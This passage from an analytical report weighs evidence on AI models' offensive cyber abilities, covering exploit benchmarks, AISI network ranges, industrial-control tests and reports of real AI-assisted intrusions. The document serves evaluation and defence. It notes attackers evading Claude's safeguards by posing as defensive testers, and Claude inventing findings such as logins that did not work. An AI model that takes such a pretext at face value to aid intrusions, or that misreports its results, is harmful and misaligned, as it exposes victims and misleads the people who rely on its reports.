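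In response, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it. OpenAI first reported a score of 5.5% for Sol, then noted that a limit on the number of steps had lowered this score and that Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits.

The fall from 100% to 39% overstates the effect of contamination. ExploitBench gives partial credit and counts the best of several attempts, while the new set measures how often the agent gets all the way to running code. Since 39% of 20 is not a whole number, the score is presumably an average over repeated attempts. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control, which would make a score of 100% impossible. Sol's score fell by more percentage points than Astra's, from 78.5% to 11.5% at best, which also suggests that the new test is harder for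 reasons besides unfamiliarity.

OpenAI has published results on several other tests that differ in how much memory could help. The figures below are OpenAI's own and, except for ExploitBench, measure only complete solutions.

| Test | Material | Could training data contain the answers? | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 published V8 flaws | Yes | 78.5% | 100% |
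| ExploitGym | 869 tasks based on known flaws in various software | Yes, though a judge rejects exploits that use a different flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 newer V8 flaws | Unlikely | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits | 39.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 tasks, all but one using an unpublished flaw | Unlikely | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs derived from 19 private ones | Unlikely | 55.9% | 88.0% |

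Astra far outperforms Sol on all three tests where memory could help only a little. So although contamination may have inflated the perfect score, it cannot explain the improvement from Sol to Astra. During the test on newer flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have remembered from a published account.

### Whether the claims about Mythos were hype

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it at first limited access to partners who would use it to secure important software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

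Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Its general method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a good result on a hard test counts for more, and models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Epoch also adjusted for tasks that cannot be solved. For example, ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code, so Epoch treated 65% as full marks.

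On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 or 3 months ahead. Epoch gives two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one that partners received in April. Others used tests so close to saturation that a better model could barely score higher.

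The jump came largely from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and an Anthropic benchmark of financial programs that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Three of them use flaws that were already known, so contamination could account for some of the lead. AISI's ranges are less exposed to this problem because AISI built them itself. The lead is probably real, but its size is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval doesn't account for a problem that several of the tests share.

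Epoch was more cautious about finding flaws than about exploiting them, because it knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding them. It counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code.

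Epoch concluded that the model was a large advance in writing exploits and a less certain one in finding flaws, and that its abilities were not just hype. The curl case covers a single, unusually clean program, so it is little evidence about the neglected software a small utility might run. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about skill, because damage also depends on who gets access to a model, whether its safeguards hold and whether anyone wants to use it to cause harm.

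### What skill tests leave out

Capture-the-flag tasks are built around a weakness that can be exploited, so an agent doesn't have to work out whether one exists. A real intruder has to decide which of a thousand machines to attack and when to give up on one. AISI's tests also carry no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so an agent can try a hundred easily detected approaches and still get full marks if one works. The skills AISI lists, such as cryptography and web exploitation, do not include knowledge of physical infrastructure, such as what happens to a water main when a pump stops.

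On the other hand, testing the model without a human partner makes the scores too low. A hacker who supplied the judgement and left the technical work to the model might get much further than either would alone.

Single tasks also don't reflect the length of a whole attack. An agent that passed each of 32 steps with 96% reliability would complete all 32 only about 27% of the time. Mythos Preview, which had a 73% success rate on expert tasks, finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it.

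## Measuring whole intrusions and attacks on hardened software

The 32-step attack that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts takes place in The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that simulates a company's network. The agent has to move between machines until it can copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes work such as exploring the network, stealing logins and reverse-engineering software, and groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people about 20 hours.

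### How a cyber range works

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute began building ranges. The machines in a typical capture-the-flag task all run Linux and can all reach one another. The task has few false leads and no monitoring for intruders. In a company's network, firewalls separate the machines, and an attacker spends much of the time searching systems that turn out to be useless. A document on one machine might reveal the layout of another part of the network. AISI reproduces these conditions by running many simulated computers on its own servers, so it can mix operating systems and control which machines can communicate. Ghanem thought good ranges were scarce partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

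An agent in The Last Ones starts with access to the network, so its score doesn't cover the phishing or password theft that began most of the attacks described earlier. Ghanem said AISI was doing less work on phishing because the evidence for that danger was already good, not because the danger was small. The agent has a machine with standard hacking tools and works in the usual loop. When its record grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold condenses the older parts. AISI counts the steps each run completes, so even a failed run provides information.

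The range has no defenders or defensive software. As in AISI's single-skill tasks, there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Results on The Last Ones

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. AISI then tested a version from later in Mythos Preview's development, which finished twice as often as the first. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three.

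| Model | Runs finished | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Mythos Preview seems to have got through the early steps fairly reliably and stalled on harder ones later. It completed about 220 steps in its ten runs, and the three full successes account for 96 of them, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps. If every step were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of the time would average only about 12 steps in its failed runs. With ten runs, the difference could be partly luck, and some runs may have ended because the agent used up its tokens.

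Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit that AISI uses for its time horizons. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's chart of progress against tokens used, in which the curve for GPT-4o, an older model, levels off early, while the curves for the newest models rise steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens, so it might fail fewer than seven runs in ten with a larger budget.

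The budget of 100 million tokens is also probably much cheaper than twenty hours of an expert's time. In a later AISI test, a typical run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, although prices vary between models.

### What ten attempts can establish

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were below 7%, it would complete three or more of ten runs less than 2.5% of the time. If the rate were above 65%, it would complete three or fewer, also less than 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is compatible with the result, so the three successes prove that the model can complete the attack but leave its success rate very uncertain.

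An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If p is 30%, that chance is 83%. It falls to about 30% if p is really 7%, and rises above 99% if p is 65%.

Assuming that attempts are independent is reasonable in a range where each attempt starts afresh and nobody remembers the last one. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert the staff, who could then reset passwords or disconnect machines. An attacker could avoid this by trying five different companies once each, but those attempts might still all fail for the same reason, for example if the model lacked a skill that every network required.

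The improvement from three completions to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine runs between them, one would still beat the other by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of progress. The difference between GPT-5.5's two results could easily be due to chance.

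### An open test with decoys and defences

AISI's ranges are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because its researchers work at Fudan University, not at an AI company or AISI, and have published their tests for others to run. They tested six AI agents in two settings. In one, the agent looks for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the other, it starts at the edge of a simulated company network and tries to take over as many machines as it can. The eight simulated networks contain 156 machines in total, including 113 decoys that lead nowhere.

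GPT-5.5 did best in both settings, finding 16.1% of the web flaws and completing 31.7% of the network tasks, averaged over three attempts. The network score counts progress from machine to machine rather than complete network takeovers, and it can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's three completions of The Last Ones.

The agents had at most 500 steps and two hours for each network, a severe limit that probably lowered their scores. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 concrete hints about the weaknesses in each network, its score rose only to 46.3%. Agents often wasted time on harmless machines. In one network, they broke into an internal wiki but failed to search it properly for the logins that would have taken them further. A system designed specifically for hacking failed there too.

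The results also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web flaws over three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by repeating the search, and a company that tests its own software only once with the same model could miss flaws that a second search would find.

Some of the networks had antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that exist to reveal intruders) or an AI defender that reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. When antivirus software removed an attacking agent's program, the agent could often alter the program and regain access. But the attacking agents kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. AISI's scoring does not penalise this behaviour, though a competent security team would have had many chances to notice it.

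Liu and colleagues tested models that predate GPT-6 Astra, so their conclusion that agents are not yet reliable attackers applies to an earlier generation. The tests are public, so later models could score higher simply because they were trained on them.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes another attempt to measure attacks on a defended network. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, gave each model a machine to attack from but no supporting software, and scored what the network's logs and intrusion sensors could confirm. Only Claude Mythos gained full administrative control. As the article's title indicates, the ranking no longer held once some cheap software was added, so the scaffold mattered here too.

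### Zero Energy, a hardened network

In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a range it built to be much harder than The Last Ones. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate login systems for the corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its machines. The agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers.

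The main difference is that AISI tried to secure everything in Zero Energy, and the agent had to discover whether AISI had missed something. In The Last Ones, the builders put a chain of weaknesses in the network, so they knew a solution existed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, the true success rate behind a perfect record could be as low as 74%, but that is still far more reliable than anything in the earlier results.

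| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the result surprised AISI, which had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The fastest run took the five hours given in the title and cost about $50. The agents' approach was also new to AISI. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. They had no internet access, so they could not look up a method during the test.

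A mistake in the range's router gave the agents an unintended advantage: they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise", although the agents still had no logins. The test therefore gives no evidence that the models could have got into the network from outside. The comparison between the models is still fair if Sol had the same advantage, as it presumably did. AISI plans to test both starting positions in a future version.

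AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protection for stored logins, because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but the absence of old equipment probably made it harder, because neglected machines are often the easiest way in.

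Nobody was watching the network, so Zero Energy tests a hardened target with only automated defences. A 15-hour attack gives a security team time to notice the intruder and intervene, but a company without night staff might not benefit, because its office is empty for about that long between working days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

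Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers the results a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so this minimum doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

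### Attacks on real software

Even a well-built range is a network built for a test. Irregular, the outside firm that gave Astra the single-skill challenges, also has a benchmark, FrontierCyber, that uses current, commercially available software and hardware. The agent receives an objective that a tester can verify, but there is no planted flaw, so it may have to find a zero-day or work out how to exploit a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

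Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular sorted the challenges in advance into four levels by expected difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol scored about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, though slightly higher on Hard, and Astra also scored higher on Hard than on Medium. The predictions were evidently a poor guide to what these models find difficult. The kind of flaw that a model is good at finding may be present in a product that human experts consider a hard target and absent from one that looks easy. A utility should therefore be cautious about assuming that AI will threaten its weakest software first.

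The Elite level seems to be harder for Astra than the Hard level. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the Elite level contains seven challenges. Astra failed all seven, which would have happened only about 3% of the time if they had been no harder for it than the Hard ones. But seven failures don't establish that such targets are safe, because a model that could solve one Elite challenge in ten would fail all seven 48% of the time.

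Astra found serious flaws in widely used products. It found a zero-day in a database system and developed an exploit that let it run commands on the server. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way to let an app change or delete text messages when the app had permission only to read them. It also took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed another exploit to get past it.

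Irregular also tested longer operations with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten scenarios in which an agent must plan an attack, carry it through several stages and recover from its mistakes. The average success rate was 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

Astra scored 52% in evasion, barely above Sol's 51%, although it did better on almost everything else Irregular measured. This fits the noisy behaviour that Liu and colleagues saw in older models. The evasion score is a rough measure because it comes from only part of a set of 22 challenges, but it suggests that Astra's progress has increased the danger to unmonitored networks more than to monitored ones.

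### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI had reported that Astra succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

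The two accounts are compatible. Irregular's statement covers only the targets in its own tests, so Astra could fail there and succeed elsewhere. Experts ran OpenAI's tests and could choose promising targets and recognise useful leads. Even a little guidance of this kind might explain why Astra got through a browser's sandbox in those tests. "Fully hardened" may also be stricter than "hardened", and neither company has published a definition. The accounts would conflict only if Astra got different results against the same product with the same settings, budget and human help.

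The difference matters for the Critical rating because the zero-day condition requires success against many hardened systems without human intervention. The expert-led tests show that Astra can break through strong protections, but only in two products. FrontierCyber shows that it can attack a wide variety of real products, though these were not fully hardened. Evidence of both abilities therefore comes from combining two sets of tests with different targets and different amounts of human involvement. The combined results are a reasonable basis for caution, but they don't publicly demonstrate that Astra meets the condition as written.

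Zero Energy is evidence about the other condition, which concerns developing new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI gave the agents an objective but no route, and they developed techniques AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is stronger public evidence than OpenAI presented when it announced the rating three months earlier. Its main weakness is the agents' head start, because an "end to end" attack would normally include getting into the network. If Astra also succeeds from outside the network after AISI corrects the router, there will be little reason to doubt that it meets this condition.

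OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty about the zero-day condition, without revealing any flaws, by publishing how many hardened products Astra attacked, how many it broke into and how often an expert stepped in. Two successes in two attempts would suggest that many other products are vulnerable, while two in fifty would suggest that Astra can defeat strong protections only occasionally.

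## Testing AI against industrial control systems

An agent that has taken over part of a company's network, as GPT-6 Astra did in Zero Energy, still has more to do before it can cut off anyone's water. It has to recognise the industrial equipment, understand the process well enough to do harm, and make the harm last. If a town uses 50 cubic metres of water an hour and has 600 in its tank, the taps will run for twelve hours after the pumps stop. Operators could use that time to start the pumps by hand, and a safety system might respond sooner.

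A good industrial test would score these abilities separately, because an agent may be good at finding controllers but unable to use them. It would also record what the agent breaks by accident. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disturb industrial systems, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service.

That sensitivity is one reason to test in a laboratory. Thapa and colleagues add that infrastructure has to run continuously, often includes very old equipment and leaves little time for testing, while much AI security research assumes a controlled setting. The available tests can be ranked by how much of a plant they reproduce, from a written plan to a simulated network, an emulated physical process, a real device and finally a working plant.

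### Plans and simulated networks

An AI model's ability to plan an attack can be tested without industrial equipment. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of ten AI models that had to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos gave each model information about the target, its existing access, the available actions and an objective. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the plan succeeded if it would have reached the objective in a simulator. The models didn't have to find the target, get into it or carry out any of the steps.

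Frenos counts 16,980 tests, but according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, 13,884 of them were only individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at complete plans and 576 were simulated runs. Success rates for planning varied widely.

| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
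| Best open-weight model from outside the United States | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models averaged 252 planning attempts each, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups of frontier models. Frenos classed the three high scorers as frontier models too, so the result doesn't mean that the most advanced models plan worst. Frenos has not named any of the models, and the press accounts don't explain the low scores. The three low scorers may have refused most of the requests, in which case their scores reflect their safeguards, and an attacker who got round those safeguards might get much better plans. Alternatively, they may have tried and failed because they lack the skill. Frenos could settle this by publishing how often each model refused.

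The American open-weight models scored lowest, but weak safeguards should make a model more willing to plan an attack. The scores are therefore hard to reconcile with the view Yeni Şafak attributes to the study, that the gap between commercial and open-weight models reveals differences in safeguards.

Some of the plans left out necessary steps or relied on privileges the model did not have. An expert could correct these mistakes, but a novice, who has the most to gain from a ready-made plan, is the least likely to notice a missing step. Frenos also distinguishes a model's coverage, the share of attack routes it found at least once, from its consistency, the share of attempts that worked. An attacker who can check plans before using them benefits from high coverage even when consistency is low.

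Frenos sells a platform for simulated attacks on OT, according to a press release on CIO Influence, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figures may still be right, but nobody can repeat the study without knowing which models it used. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, told Sabin that the scaffold was fairly simple and that a better one could have helped the models.

In Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step industrial range, the agent starts with access to an undefended network and has to carry out the attack as well as plan it. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking OT, because it got stuck in the IT sections of the range. The final score alone would not show that the model had little chance to attempt the OT attack.

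The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could get through the industrial sections as well. With only ten attempts, the true success rate is again very uncertain. AISI does not report where the other seven attempts ended, so it is unclear whether the office network or the industrial equipment was the bigger obstacle. The number of completed runs also doesn't show how well the model understood the physical process, because an agent might reach its objective by treating a controller as just another computer to break into.

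### An attack on an emulated water plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, runs a model water treatment plant for CISA. The model plant combines computer systems with a physical process. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to emulate attacks on it in summer 2025. The work was meant to help defenders. Security teams recreate a particular attacker's methods to see what their defences miss, then repeat the attack after making changes.

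The researchers built a scaffold called ALOHA that turned plain-language instructions into a chain of actions. They also wrote some of the tools that Claude used. Claude's task was to reproduce the attack, so it didn't have to choose a target or invent a way to harm the plant. PNNL (2026) describes an attack that took more than 100 steps and three hours, with a person guiding the system.

PNNL estimates that the same work would normally take multiple weeks. If that means three 40-hour weeks, ALOHA was 40 times as fast, since it took three hours. But this is PNNL's own estimate, and neither PNNL nor Anthropic describes a second team doing the job by hand for comparison. The three hours presumably exclude the time researchers spent building the scaffold. Anthropic says the three hours were for reconstructing the attack, while PNNL says they were for defending against it, which could include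 more work.

During one run, a ready-made tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known technique that did the same job. Anthropic rightly presents this as a sign of resourcefulness. It is evidence that Claude could recover from a setback on an ordinary computer, but it has little bearing on whether Claude understood water treatment.

The exercise is better evidence that AI can help experts than that it can carry out attacks on its own. PNNL's researchers already knew how to attack the plant, and the model saved them time. It might do the same for a state team with similar knowledge. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that PNNL hopes eventually to release ALOHA as open source. Small utilities that can't afford a team of testers could benefit, but attackers could download it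 too.

### Tests on real equipment

A real controller can behave in ways that a simulation omits, and it can break. The security company Forescout tested whether Claude could help adapt an exploit from one model of programmable logic controller (PLC) to a similar one. Jones (2026) reported the results on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* and noted that water utilities use such controllers.

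Forescout gave Claude a working exploit for the first controller, the second controller's software, analysis tools and a physical device to test on. Claude succeeded in running code of the attacker's choice on the second controller, but a researcher had to steer it away from dead ends and help it interpret the software. The researchers also switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.6 partway through. The final stage cost $535.74 in model fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days.

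After that, Claude took only 12 minutes to write two programs that made the controller send a harmless signal. The researchers then asked for a program that would let an attacker keep remote control of it. One of Claude's attempts permanently damaged the controller.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and left the controller working. The test therefore did not show any uplift for an expert. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* argues, correctly, that $500 would not deter a state. The expert's time is the greater constraint. At the same rate, adapting the exploit to 100 different controllers would cost about $54,000 in fees and take about 850 hours of sessions with a specialist on hand. However, an exploit for one model of controller should work on other units that run the same software, so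 an attacker could spread that money and time over many plants.

Breaking the controller would be a failure for a spy who wanted to stay hidden, but perhaps not for a saboteur. A permanently damaged controller is harder to recover from than the erased devices in the 2023 Iranian campaign, because the utility has to replace it. However, Forescout's controller was not running anything, so the test does not show what customers would have noticed.

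Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory that the consulting firm Booz Allen built in Virginia. It has hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in zones like those of a factory. The AI models tested there knew the boundaries of the networks they could attack but received no engineering documents or guidance on OT. They met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. For the last, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first.

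The models could recognise equipment. One identified a protective relay as critical to safety after detecting its network traffic. In another test, a model altered the wrong version of an operator's screen, found that the display had not changed, and then took over the screens in the control room. However, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from being started remotely.

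In the fastest run that Help Net Security mentions, a model went from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. GPT-6 Astra had a median time of 42.6 hours in Zero Energy. The difference probably comes more from the targets than from the models, because the models in Booz Allen's laboratory relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Firewalls and security software slowed them or flagged their activity, but they often found another route. The 16-minute run therefore shows the risk to a plant that still has factory passwords, as Aliquippa's did in 2023, but it is a poor estimate of how long an attack would take at a plant that has changed them.

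Meeting all eight objectives is also less informative than a success rate, because Help Net Security does not give the number of attempts and there may have been many failures. Booz Allen set the objectives itself and sells security services to industrial companies. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 assessments of industrial systems. Booz Allen's knowledge of real plants may have made the laboratory more realistic, but the company also profits if the results frighten potential clients.

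### The ladder of industrial tests

The ladder ranks tests by how closely the target resembles a plant. A model tested on a higher rung is not necessarily more capable or more independent. For example, Claude needed far more help with Forescout's real controller than Mythos Preview needed in a simulated network.

| Rung | Test | What people contributed | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
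| Plan | Frenos | Information about the target, initial access and a list of possible actions | Whether the model could carry out its plan |
| Simulated network | AISI's Cooling Tower | Initial access | Whether the model could succeed against defenders |
| Emulated process | PNNL | The attack to reproduce, some of the tools, and guidance | Whether the model could devise an attack on the process |
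| Real device | Forescout | A working exploit for a similar device, and constant help | Whether controlling the device would disrupt a service |
| Real devices in a laboratory plant | Booz Allen | Network boundaries, and approval of physical actions | How long the effects would last, and how often the attack would work |
| Working plant | None of these tests | | Everything that depends on real operators and customers |

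None of these five tests took place in a working plant, and the published results do not measure how long a physical effect would have lasted while operators tried to reverse it. The closest any test came to physical harm was moving a robotic arm, and a person approved that movement in advance. The tests are therefore much better evidence that AI can reach and command industrial equipment than that it could keep a town without water for eight hours.

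Some of this evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Testers could put an experienced operator in the control room of a laboratory plant, tell them to keep it running, and time how long each disruption lasted. A utility could also allow testing during a planned shutdown, when a mistake would not affect customers, though testers would learn little about the process from a stopped plant.

Both tests used older models. PNNL used Claude Sonnet 4, which was already outdated when Anthropic described the exercise. The strongest model in Forescout's test, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished The Last Ones, while later models completed much harder attacks. A newer model might need less help with the controller, but it is unclear how much less. Forescout's problem involved closed software on a small device with few tools for seeing what had gone wrong, so success on an office network may not carry over.

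### How far local knowledge protects a plant

Even if all of these results are right, AI may not soon cause serious damage to real plants. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers often lack the knowledge to turn access into damage. Two water plants may use the same controller for different pumps, and the drawings may not include a valve added ten years ago, so an attack that works at one plant may do nothing at the other. The software that cut power near Kyiv in 2016 had a similar limitation.

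The counterargument is that AI makes this knowledge easier to get. An intruder who finds an unfamiliar device can ask a model what it is and why it matters. In a real intrusion at a Mexican water utility, Claude singled out an industrial interface for the intruder, although SecurityWeek reports that the attempts to log in failed. Help Net Security considers the identification more important than the failed login, because not knowing what to target had kept such attacks rare. It contrasts the case with ZionSiphon, malware whose developers could not identify the right targets themselves.

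Booz Allen's test partly supports the reply. The models had no engineering documents, yet they found the controllers and worked out what some of the equipment was for. The devices were standard, though, and their makers publish manuals. A model can learn from a manual how a relay works, but not that a particular plant's backup pump has been out of order since March or that the night operator always checks the tank level in person.

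Much of what an attacker needs lies between these extremes, in a utility's own drawings, maintenance records and emails. An intruder can steal these files from the office network, and AI could greatly reduce the time needed to read them. The Russian security company Kaspersky has suggested public AI models as another source, according to Help Net Security. It thinks industrial firms are asking these models about their OT problems and that knowledge of the field is building up there. This worry is more speculative than stolen files, because whether any of that knowledge reaches an attacker depends on what the AI companies do with their customers' questions.

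The need for local knowledge also protects plants against some kinds of harm more than others. An attacker who wants to damage a pump without setting off its safety system needs to know a lot about that pump. An attacker who only wants to stop the plant needs to know far less, as the 2020 shutdown at the American gas company showed. AI could therefore make it easier to shut down a plant without supplying much local knowledge.

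An experiment could measure how much knowledge of a particular plant helps an AI model attack it. Testers could run the same model against a laboratory plant many times, giving it accurate drawings in half of the runs and none in the other half. If the model did much worse without the drawings, utilities would have good reason to guard their engineering files as carefully as their passwords. If it did about equally well, they would have little reason to count on an attacker's ignorance of the plant.

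## Judging reports of attackers who used AI

Real attacks involve the operators and customers that laboratory plants lack, but they are not controlled experiments. The public learns about them from companies and governments that saw part of an attack and decided to publish. A model provider such as Anthropic can read what an attacker typed and what the model did, but it knows the victim's network mainly from the model's descriptions of it. A victim knows what it lost but may not be able to tell whether an AI was involved, because a password guess from an AI looks much like one from a person. An investigator who finds the attacker's server may recover scripts and saved conversations, though perhaps not all of them.

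Six questions help to separate strong reports from weak ones:

- Who saw the AI at work: the model provider, the victim or an investigator?
- What did the AI do?
- What did people do?
- What did the attackers get into?
- What damage followed?
- What does the reporter gain by publishing?

Headlines often fail to distinguish between attempted attacks, successful break-ins and actual damage. For example, if an AI-written script tried to log in to 500 water utilities, got into four and changed nothing, "AI attacks 500 water utilities" and "No town loses water" would both be accurate headlines.

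Almost everyone who can see these attacks sells security products, sells AI models or wants utilities to take precautions. Their reports can still be true. A company has little reason to invent details that embarrass it or weaken its sales pitch, so those details deserve more trust than the ones that help it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached some of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers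 got past its safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests.

The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. An agent can send thousands of requests in the time a person takes to make one decision, so the AI's share would look larger if Anthropic counted actions than if it counted important decisions. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. If they chose the targets and approved each break-in, they may have supplied most of the judgement while doing little of the work. The percentage also doesn't measure how much AI added to what the attackers could do, because a state-backed group could have hired more hackers instead.

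People also built the scaffold around Claude. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as groups it rated as medium risk. Anthropic thought the campaign stood out because of the way an agent linked the stages. This fits the laboratory results, where a better scaffold could raise a model's score considerably.

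Anthropic acknowledged that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results. Anthropic had to check them too, because a model's report of a break-in is poor evidence until the targeted company confirms it.

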